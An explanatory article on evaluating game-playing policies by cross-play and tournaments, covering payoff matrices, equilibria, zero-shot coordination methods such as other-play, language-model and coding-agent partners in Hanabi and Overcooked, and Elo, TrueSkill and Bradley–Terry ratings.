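# Cross-play evaluation of policies in multi-agent games: consistent rankings and emergent exploit chains

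## Policies, games and the table of results

Cross-play evaluation compares game-playing systems by having them play against one another or together as partners. Researchers use it for games of two or more players, from chess and poker to negotiation, where there is no answer key and the value of a move depends on what the other players do. The systems being compared are policies, which are rules that map what a player has observed to its next action or to probabilities over actions. Organisers run a tournament, record the results of the pairings in a table, and usually reduce the table to a ranking. Ranking is harder than it looks because a policy's score depends on which policies it plays with or against.

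Which of two policies ranks higher can depend on the opponent they face. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool of 43 players from competitions of the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 throws. Three very simple programs in the pool show the effect. ROCKBOT always throws rock. R226BOT ignores its opponent and throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. COPYBOT throws whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous throw. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Against R226BOT, ROCKBOT gains an average of 0.4 points a throw (0.6 from the scissors, less 0.2 from the paper) and COPYBOT gains only 0.16, so ROCKBOT looks like the better player. Against ROCKBOT, COPYBOT looks better because it throws paper every time after the first and averages almost a full point a throw, whereas a second ROCKBOT can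 only draw.

### What counts as one policy

Policies come in three common forms. A hand-coded program such as ROCKBOT is the easiest to describe. A trained network stores its behaviour in numerical weights, and the same network at two points in its training counts as two policies. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes a ranking of 56 saved versions of the chess system AlphaZero, in which the version from 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, above several that had trained for longer. A prompted policy consists of a language model, its prompt and its scaffold (or harness), the software that turns the game state into text, reads a move from the model's reply and handles illegal moves.

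Policies of all these kinds can compete in one tournament. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that drew 944 entries from 76 teams. In one division, an 8-billion-parameter model that its team had trained on the games finished ahead of entries that only prompted much larger models. Another team had its model write code to work out legal moves, so its entry was partly a prompted policy and partly a program.

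A model's name is not enough to identify a prompted policy. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested this on hexfolk, a small two-player strategy game that Lucca wrote so that no model could have seen it in training. Two entrants used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but one wrote its moves as free text and the other picked from a numbered menu of legal moves. The menu version won 41 of their 50 games, lost 5 and drew 4, largely because the free-text version hardly ever produced a valid move.

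Changing the advice a model receives can matter as much as changing the format. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a text-based war game in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5. Without changing Haiku's weights, they then gave it a handbook of advice that a stronger model had distilled from Haiku's earlier games. With the handbook, Haiku won 55% of twenty games against Sonnet. It never beat Claude Opus 5, with or without the handbook, so the handbook's value depended on the opponent.

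The wording of a prompt may also affect rankings, even when the rules stay the same. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, under five prompts that stated identical rules in different settings, such as a gladiator's arena, a spy's briefing and a friendly games night. The order of the six models changed from prompt to prompt. Luck decides many short poker matches, so some of this variation is probably noise, but it would be rash to assume that all of it is.

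What, then, must stay fixed for a prompted policy to count as the same entrant? At the least:

- the model version, with its sampling settings and reasoning budget
- the full text of the prompt, including any notes or memory with which the model starts
- the tools that it may call
- the code that parses its replies and handles the invalid ones

Game Arena, a continuing tournament for language models that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle, treats a model with a changed harness as a new submission. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models that re-entered under a new harness rose by 21 to 101 Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of games. Fifteen models that kept their old submissions moved by at most 27 points. The comparison is imperfect because ratings depend on the pool, which grew from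 23 models to 39 over the same period, but the gap between the two groups is wide. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, lists every contestant as a pair of model and harness.

The rule allows randomness, since a policy may consist of probabilities, and learning within a match, which is part of how the policy plays. It excludes learning that carries over from one match to the next, because the entrant would then change between the first round and the last. The organisers of the *MINDGAMES* contest let teams revise their agents during an open stage, then froze the submissions and reset the ratings before the final.

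### Three kinds of game

What it means for one policy to be better than another depends on how the players' interests relate.

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In Colonel Blotto, for example, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. The larger force on each field takes it, and whoever takes more fields wins the round. "Better" fairly clearly means taking more from one's opponents here, but it doesn't specify which opponents.

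A common-payoff game gives every player the same score. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's hand except their own, and the group must play its cards in the right order using a few permitted hints. When a pair does badly, nobody can tell from the score which player was at fault, and one policy is better than another only relative to a particular set of partners with whom it achieves a higher joint score.

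Most negotiations are mixed-motive, meaning that the players share some interests but not others. In the Bargaining game at Game Arena, two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each knows only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they fail to agree in time. A "better" result can mean several things in such a game, and these may conflict. If one deal pays a player 6 and its counterpart 5, and another pays them 4 and 1, the first is better for both, but the second puts the player further ahead of its counterpart.

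Tournament scoring often settles this question implicitly. Plomecka and colleagues reduce each episode to a win, a draw or a loss for their combined leaderboard, which discards the size of the deal. In the *MINDGAMES* contest's prisoner's dilemma, three players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray one another, and whoever finishes with the highest total receives +1 while everyone else receives −1. An entrant that lowers every player's total, including its own, still scores +1 if it finishes first. Each round remains mixed-motive, but the tournament scoring is closer to that of a purely competitive game.

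Some games combine types. Codenames, a word-guessing game for two teams of two, is common-payoff inside each team and zero-sum between the teams.

### Filling the payoff matrix

The simplest tournament is the round robin, in which every policy plays every other policy. With n policies there are n(n−1)/2 pairings, so the ten original entrants in *SWE-Duel* have 45. The average result of each pairing goes into the payoff matrix, a table with a row and a column for every policy.

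Lucca ran such a round robin with four programs that use no language model. Random picks any legal move. Lookahead tries each legal move and chooses the one that leads to the best-looking position. Rule follows a short priority list (capture a city if possible, otherwise make a winning attack, and so on). Greedy-normal is the game's own tuned opponent. Each pair played 200 games, 100 from each seat. The table shows the points the row program scored against the column program, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

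| | greedy-normal | rule | lookahead | random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy-normal | – | 133 | 144.5 | 196 | 157.8 |
| rule | 67 | – | 139 | 196 | 134.0 |
| lookahead | 55.5 | 61 | – | 194 | 103.5 |
| random | 4 | 4 | 6 | – | 4.7 |

Opposite cells add up to 200 because the two policies in each game split one point. The diagonal cells are where a policy would play a copy of itself. In a game like this one, with the seats balanced, they are uninformative because a policy must break even with itself on average. In a common-payoff game, the diagonal holds the self-play scores, which can differ greatly from the rest of the row.

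Unusually, each program in this table beats every program below it, so any sensible way of averaging gives the same order. The entries are still estimates. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the exact payoff table is rarely known and has to be estimated from observed games. The table also shows that a hand-coded program can be hard to beat. The rule-based program, only a few lines long, won all 50 games against each of the four language-model agents that Lucca entered. Those agents used small models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the result is not evidence about the strongest models.

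The result of a game can depend on who moves first. In Four in a Row the first player can force a win, and in Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games at Game Arena. Comparing policies A and B therefore takes two measurements, one with each moving first. The full table has rows for policies in the first seat and columns for policies in the second, and the two cells for a pair no longer mirror each other. Averaging the two cells gives a table like the one above. When the roles differ more, as with attacker and defender, the rows and columns may hold different sets of policies. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) describes this arrangement.

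Each additional player adds a dimension to the table of results. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) notes that the size of the table is the product of the number of strategies each player has. The final stage of the three-player prisoner's dilemma at NeurIPS had 41 entrants, who could form 10,660 different trios, but it ran only 1,012 games, so most of that table must be empty.

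Even two-player tournaments rarely fill every cell of the results table with the same number of games. Artiles and colleagues had 18 models play ten opponents each, which covers 90 of the 153 possible pairings. At Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues stopped pairings early once their order looked settled, so they played 147,015 episodes instead of the 384,200 that equal treatment would have taken. Playing fewer games is reasonable, but it requires a rating model to make up for the missing ones.

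### Best response and Nash equilibrium

One can treat the payoff matrix itself as a game in which each player's only move is to choose a policy to play on its behalf. Two ideas from game theory then apply, and they are easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. If the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then rock scores s − p on average, paper scores r − s, and scissors scores p − r. Against R226BOT, which throws them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, these averages are 0.4, −0.4 and 0, so the best response is to throw rock every time. That policy is ROCKBOT, which loses to anyone who throws paper, so a best response to one opponent may do badly against others.

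A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The three averages above always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be beaten. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, so the only equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape a third of the time. Each player's expected score is then zero, which is called the value of the game, and no opponent can lower it.

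The player who mixes evenly also scores zero against ROCKBOT, even though ROCKBOT is easy to beat. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game protects a player from being exploited, but it isn't designed to exploit other players' mistakes.

The equilibrium also depends on which policies are available. In the four-program hexfolk table, both sides choose greedy-normal at equilibrium because it beats the other three programs. Lucca later added a stronger search program that won 91% of its games against greedy-normal, so this was no longer an equilibrium.

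An equilibrium guarantees less outside zero-sum games. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right, even though each drives safely among people who share their convention.

### Which question the table answers

The "best" policy in a table can mean the one that wins most against this pool, the one that is hardest to beat, or the one that works well with unfamiliar partners, and these may be different policies.

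Row averages show which policy wins most, but only against the pool tested. Lanctot and colleagues found that, among the rock-paper-scissors programs, PHASENBOTT gained an average of 232 points per match, well ahead of SHOFAR's 152.

The worst entry in each row shows which policy is hardest to beat. PHASENBOTT lost 112 points a match to its toughest opponent in the pool and SHOFAR lost only 17, which reverses their order by average gain. Lanctot and colleagues subtract the worst loss from the average gain to get a single figure. This puts SHOFAR ahead, but only because it gives the two quantities equal weight, and someone who cared mainly about winning tournaments might weight them differently. A policy can also do well on both measures. GREENBERG, which won the second of the original competitions, had the highest average gain, 288 points, and lost fewer than 4 to its toughest opponent. The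 worst loss within a pool is only a lower bound on what a policy could lose to an opponent built to beat it, which is what exploitability measures.

Testing how well a policy works with strangers requires games with some common interest, played with unfamiliar partners, and many tables include no such matches. Game Arena includes two team games, a Codenames-like word game and a coin-collecting game in which teammates cannot talk. In both, each team consists of two instances of the same model. A high rank in these games is evidence that a model coordinates well with its own copy, but such scores can fall a long way when the partner is not a copy.

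## Cross-play: pairing policies that were made separately

In cross-play, researchers train several policies separately and then have them play together, to test how each performs with players it did not train with. Cross-play matters most in common-payoff games, where coordinating with a new partner is called zero-shot coordination. The policies' designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game.

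### Two scores and a gap

Suppose each training run for a two-player game yields one policy per seat. Run A yields A₁ and A₂, and run B yields B₁ and B₂. Write J(x, y) for the average joint score when x takes the first seat and y the second. The self-play score of run A is

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

and the cross-play score of runs A and B averages the two mixed teams:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

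With more runs, the self-play to cross-play gap is the average SP over all runs minus the average XP over all pairs of different runs.

A large gap means that the policies rely on something their training partners share and strangers don't, which is often a private code. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays a letter from A to D. Bob sees the letter and guesses the number, and the pair gains 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. There are 24 ways to match letters to numbers, all equally good as long as both players use the same one. If Alice uses a random code and Bob sticks to his own, he is right a quarter of the time on average, so the pair loses an average of half a point per round, while a pair trained together gains 1 point. But the game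 lasts 16 rounds and Bob learns the true number after each, so he can work out a stranger's code during play if he keeps track. In games like this one, cross-play also measures how quickly a policy adapts.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses an even simpler game to show why self-play training goes wrong. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward; otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9.

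In self-play training, one learner controls both players, so it settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0. Which of the nine it chooses is random, so learners from two separate runs agree with probability 1/9, and their expected cross-play score is about 0.11. Two strangers would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out, but a learner that maximises its self-play score will never choose it.

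Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, which changes the learner's objective. The method requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of positions and moves that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. During training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, so the learner maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

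In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the odd one where it is. If a policy pulls the odd lever with probability q, both players pull it with probability q². Both pull one of the others with probability (1 − q)², and after the shuffle these match one time in nine. The expected score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which peaks at 0.9 when q = 1. In 30 training runs, other-play settled on the 0.9 lever, and its policies scored as well with policies from other runs as with their training partners. Compared with policies trained by ordinary self-play, they scored 0.1 lower in self-play and about 0.79 higher in cross-play.

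Other-play can still fail when the best solutions tie. Suppose the game had another lever that paid 1.8 half of the time and nothing otherwise. It would also be worth 0.9 on average, but no relabelling turns it into the lever that always pays 0.9, so other-play could settle on either and two runs could choose different levers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play is not optimal because it can fail to break ties between incompatible best solutions. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is the sort of private agreement that zero-shot coordination is meant to do without, so they concluded that the formal problem did not capture the intended one.

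### What happens in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, in which two players can score at most 25 points. They compared four training methods. The first was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play learner. The other three added other-play to SAD, added a training task in which the network predicts whether its own cards are playable, or did both. They trained 12 policies with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Every pair of policies from the same method played 10,000 games.

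| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the table are nearly equal, and they don't predict the cross-play scores. The cross-play score in the top row collapsed because the policies used different meanings for the same hint. One policy hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the other policy took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play shuffles the colours, which makes codes that depend on a specific colour useless, but a code that treats every colour alike still works. For example, one other-play policy used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

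Hu and colleagues call this kind of cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people, reasoning that a method whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to work with anyone else. They also tested play with people directly. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play policy and one with a published self-play policy, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play policy and 9.15 with the self-play policy. The self-play policy had scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed from it only in their seeds, far above its score with people. Cross-play between seeds can rule a method out, but it only tests a policy with partners trained by the same method.

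### Joint-policy correlation

Before these experiments, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already compared policies that trained together with policies that didn't. It introduced joint-policy correlation, an early measure of how far policies overfit to the partners or opponents they trained with. The training is repeated d times, and a table is filled with one entry for each way of choosing every player's policy from those runs. With n players the table has dⁿ entries, so five runs of a four-player game give 625 groups, and in only five of these did all four players train together. In many of the others, some of the players trained together, for instance only the third and fourth.

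Each player has its own payoff table, so the measure also works when the players' payoffs differ. For a game with non-negative scores, a convenient summary is the percentage drop in average score from groups that trained together to the other groups. For the Hanabi policies above, this drop is 89% for plain SAD and 8% for SAD with both additions.

### How strange is the stranger?

Separately made policies may come from the same program run with different random seeds, from two programs that implement the same algorithm, from two different algorithms, or from a method that was never meant to produce good partners. Pairings across seeds test whether a training method reliably produces compatible behaviour. Pairings across implementations test whether the published description of an algorithm is enough for compatibility, which is closer to what happens when two companies adopt it. When the algorithms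 also differ, any success must come from the game itself or from common background knowledge. Partners that were not built to coordinate are the hardest test, because they may rely on codes that a new partner could not guess.

The choice of partners can reverse a ranking. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored several methods in two-player Hanabi in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, once by pairing policies from different training seeds and once by pairing them with 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods. Off-belief learning trains a policy to read its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them by a fixed rule, such as picking at random, so that a hint means only what the rules of the game make it mean. The paper's own method, ScaPT, trains a policy with a varied population of partners.

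| Training method | Partners from the same method | 40 self-play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning is the best of the four in one column and the worst in the other. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. That conclusion seems too strong, because the 40 partners use private codes and self-play policies do badly even with one another, so a low score is partly due to the partners. Scores also vary with the kind of stranger. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired published off-belief policies with bots trained on records of human games, and the pairs averaged 19.70. The same policies scored 5.19 with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the conventions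 of a group of human players.

### Does the implementation matter?

A published algorithm leaves many details open, so two teams that implement it will write different programs. But most research on zero-shot coordination has tested a single program with several seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They implemented other-play in 22 versions for Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. All 22 used the same basic learning algorithm, independent PPO, but differed in network design, in how strongly training rewarded randomness, and in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. They trained each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies.

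Wolski and colleagues then discarded every version with an average self-play score below 5. Two policies that cannot play will fail together whatever their conventions, which would have made the comparison less clear. The filter removed half of the versions and left 11, with 88 policies. The result therefore covers only implementations that work. This is a mild restriction, because a developer can measure self-play without a partner and is unlikely to release a program that fails at it.

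Among the remaining versions, policies from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 when paired, and policies from different implementations averaged 4.85. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure (the 95% intervals are 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94). Every remaining version averaged at least 5 in self-play, so pairing policies from different seeds lowered scores, but pairing different implementations caused no detectable further drop.

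The uncertainty is easy to underestimate because the 28 pairs formed by eight policies are not independent measurements. Each policy appears in seven of them. In one implementation, three policies were noticeably weaker than the other five. At least one of the three takes part in 18 of the 28 pairs, so three unlucky training runs could make the whole implementation look like a bad partner. For their intervals, Wolski and colleagues let each seed contribute only one pairing per implementation. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around a few separate values, and an evaluation with few seeds may miss a cluster.

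This supports the shortcut, but the evidence comes from one game, one basic learning algorithm and one method of coordination. A single team wrote all 22 versions by varying known options. Teams working separately might misread the description in ways these versions don't cover, or disagree about which relabellings count as symmetries of the game.

### Language models as partners

Different companies train their language models on much of the same text, presumably including advice on how to play Hanabi, so the models might share conventions without having been trained together. The evidence on this has changed quickly.

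In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (January 2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi, nearly always in teams of copies. Their one cross-play experiment put a single Grok 3 Mini into teams of two to five players that otherwise consisted of o4-mini. Teams of Grok alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Separately trained networks, by contrast, often do far worse together than either does alone. The result is evidence against a disastrous clash between the two models, but it doesn't show that they understood each other fully. Replacing a weak player with a stronger one should raise the score anyway, and this gain could hide some coordination problems. Both models also used the same scaffold, which had them write down what they inferred about everyone's cards. The evidence covers only two models,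 and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary.

A clash between models is easier to see in a smaller game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine small games, including Cat & Dog. Alice sees an animal, and Bob must guess whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. (Either player can also bail out for a point or less.) If Bob reads the light as Alice meant it with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. It therefore beats removing the wall only when p is above 0.75, and strangers have no grounds for that much confidence.

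The models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that either code was arbitrary, then chose "on" for cat because cat was the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a warning and guessed dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall over 95% of the time. Newer models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

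Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In a variant of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff (1.01) than the rest, and a big red arrow marked another. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs that would play the game with an unknown partner. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Either choice would have worked if both models had made it. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped, and in Cat & Dog it led the models to remove the wall consistently. But in games where players have to develop a convention during play, the same instruction made them too cautious to form one.

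Chirra and colleagues reached a much more favourable result in November 2026 with newer models and a different set-up. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a policy as code. It could test drafts only in self-play, although its instructions said the final policy would play with independently written partners. Each model made six policies in isolated sessions with differently worded prompts, and every pairing of policies played 1,024 games.

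One of the test games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare orders together. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a team can finish below zero. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores on three of the six kitchen layouts. In the first, a cook who doesn't know the recipe can infer it from what the partner puts into the pot. In the second, pressing a button reveals the recipe for a small point penalty. In the third, the cooks have to work out a signalling code during the game. The scores for trained networks come from earlier work that used ten seeds.

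| How the policies were made | Inferred recipe | Reveal button | Code formed in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-play training | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 |
| Code by Claude Opus 5 | 202 / 193 | 139 / 130 | 209 / 120 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra | 213 / 211 | 138 / 137 | 214 / 177 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 |

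With the reveal button, the self-play networks earn more than the coding agents when paired with their training partners, but lose points with anyone else. The coding agents' scores differ little between self-play and cross-play except on the third layout, where the policies by Claude Opus 5 lose 89 points in cross-play. In Yokai with nine cards, the policies by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, while other-play averaged 6.6 and 4.8.

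Pairings between policies from different models are more informative than pairings among one model's six policies, which all come from the same weights. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, the cross-model pairings scored higher than the best trained networks had even across seeds of a single method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, although some pairings fell short of their self-play scores. The Hanabi results were more mixed. Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 20.55 in self-play and 19.50 across runs, well below the roughly 24 that the best trained networks reach on both. With the Will-Hanabi bot, however, they averaged 14.87, while those networks scored between 4 and 6. When the agent also received a written description of the bot's conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

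Two findings suggest that the models had not simply memorized how to solve these benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts when asked, and the agents also did well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. On one of these, self-play networks scored 90 with their training partners and 31 with partners they had not trained with, while the corresponding scores for GPT-6 Astra's policies were 74 and 66. General knowledge from common training text may still help the policies coordinate, much as common knowledge helps people cooperate with strangers.

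There are two likely reasons why these results differ from those of Hayler and colleagues, whose models wrote their programs in one attempt. One is that the models are newer. Even when GPT-6 Astra had to write a policy in a single attempt, it beat the best trained networks across seeds in nine of ten environments. The other is that the models could test and revise their drafts. For all three models in that comparison, and in every environment, the final policies coordinated better on average than the first drafts.

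When Chirra and colleagues instead told the agents to maximise self-play, the more capable models reached higher self-play scores and showed larger gaps. A gap may therefore reflect what a policy's maker was aiming for rather than an inability to do better with unfamiliar partners.

### Clashing conventions or plain incompetence?

A low cross-play score can mean that the policies' conventions clash or that the policies cannot play the game. The self-play score helps to tell these apart. SAD policies score 2.52 points in Hanabi with partners they did not train with. They can play the game, because they score 23.97 with their training partners. In the 16-card version of Yokai, by contrast, policies that the weaker model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote averaged only 0.4 in self-play and 0.0 in cross-play, so changing partners could barely lower their score.

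A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mislead in the same way. On the kitchen layout with the inferred recipe, a method that Chirra and colleagues tested, which trains a policy with a varied population, scored 10 in self-play and 11 in cross-play. Ni and colleagues measure how similar two policies are by dividing their cross-play score by the average of their self-play scores. By a similar ratio, the policies in this kitchen would count as fully compatible, although they deliver almost nothing. Evaluators need the cross-play score itself to judge whether a team performs well, and the gap or the ratio to help explain why.

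High self-play scores with low cross-play scores have two possible explanations. The partners may use different codes, or a stranger's moves may lead to positions that did not come up in a policy's training, where a neural network can behave erratically. Ni and colleagues point to this second danger. Relabelling the signals is a way to check whether different codes are the cause. If Alice in Cat & Dog turns the light on for a cat and off for a dog, and Bob reads it the other way round, they lose 10 points every time. Swapping the meaning of the light for Bob alone makes them gain 10 every time, which shows that the code was their only problem. Several of the models that Hayler and colleagues tested turned the light on for both animals. That signal carries no information, so a Bob who guesses from it averages zero with or without the swap. In Hanabi one could try all 120 ways of relabelling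 the five colours, though this would not fix a disagreement about, say, which card a hint refers to.

Filtering out weak policies before cross-play, as Wolski and colleagues did, removes much of the ambiguity, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. In the lever game, keeping only policies with self-play scores above 0.95 would discard every policy that pulls the 0.9 lever, the only ones that can reliably coordinate with a stranger.

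## Ratings from head-to-head results, and the cycles they cannot show

Organisers of competitive game tournaments usually turn the table of results into ratings, one number for each policy. Ratings are easier to read than a long table, and they can be used to predict results between policies that have never played each other. But they depend on an assumption about how the results of different pairings are related, and that assumption is badly wrong for some sets of policies.

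### From results to ratings

Most rating systems for two-player games build on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each policy i a positive strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A policy of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in three games out of four. The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess players, expresses strength as a rating, R = 400 log₁₀ γ. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

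P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Only the gap between two ratings matters, so a leaderboard can start from any number. Every 400 points of gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On the Game Arena leaderboard that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points and Gemini 4 Argon is second with 361. With a 63-point lead, Carbon should score 1/(1 + 10^(−63/400)), or about 59%, against Argon, counting a draw as half a win. GPT-6 Luna is last, 346 points behind Carbon, and should score about 12% against it.

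One way to obtain the ratings is to fit them to all the results at once, by choosing the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a simple test for when the ratings fit a table of win rates as well as they can: the wins that the formula predicts for each policy, added up over all its opponents, must equal the wins it actually had. If every pair has played equally often, the ratings therefore rank the policies by total wins. The order in which the games took place makes no difference. (A policy that won every game would need an infinite rating, so practical fits include a small correction that keeps the numbers finite.)

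The other way is to adjust two players' ratings after each game between them, as chess federations do. The winner takes points from the loser according to

new Rᵢ = old Rᵢ + K (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the score that the formula predicted, and K sets the size of the step, typically 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win, which the formula expects 76% of the time, and drops about 24 for a loss.

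With this method, the order of the games matters. Suppose two new players start level and K is 32. A wins the first game and moves 32 points ahead. B wins the second, gains more points for beating a higher-rated player, and ends up 3 points ahead, although each has won once. A Bradley–Terry fit to both games would rate them equal. Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but not for a frozen policy, whose skill stays the same. The two methods can disagree in practice. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of the card game Exploding Kittens, ratings updated during training gave a different order from a later Bradley–Terry fit.

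### Games with many players

The Bradley–Terry formula covers one winner and one loser. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, also handles matches between several players or teams. It stores each player's skill as a bell curve whose mean is the best estimate and whose width is the uncertainty. It assumes that a player's performance in a match is skill plus random variation, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that the final standings follow the order of performance. After a match, the system shifts the means towards values that make the observed standings more likely, and usually narrows the curves. A newcomer's mean moves a long way because the curve is still wide. With two players, the main difference from Elo is the shape of the curve that turns a skill gap into a win probability. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) found in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*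 that the two systems behaved similarly in almost all their experiments.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a whole finishing order. It treats the order as a series of choices, in which each player's chance of taking the next place is its share of the total strength of those still unplaced. With three players,

P(A first, B second, C third) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C)

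Under the Plackett–Luce model, three players with strengths 3, 2 and 1 finish in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With two players, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Fitting the model to complete finishing orders counts each match once, whereas splitting a three-player match into three pairwise results would treat one game as three independent pieces of evidence.

Both systems still summarise skill in one number per player (TrueSkill's width describes how uncertain that number is). Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds of A finishing ahead of B don't depend on who else is playing, which is doubtful in a game where a third player can side with one of them.

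### How Game Arena builds its leaderboard

The November 2026 leaderboard for the Game Arena tournament covers 39 language models and ten games. Plomecka and colleagues use Bradley–Terry twice, first to decide which games to play and then to compute the ratings.

The scheduler handles each game separately. Most games have a target of 20 episodes for each ordering of a pair, so a pair plays up to 40 times. The target is 40 per ordering for Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 for poker. Every few minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and estimates the confidence in which model of each pair is stronger. A pair keeps its full target up to 95% confidence, after which the target shrinks, slowly at first and then quickly. A target of 100 falls to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again and play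 resumes.

In games where the seat can matter, the scheduler can mirror an episode by running it again with the same random seed and the two models swapped. Each model then plays both sides of the same deal or starting position, which removes some luck and the average advantage of moving first.

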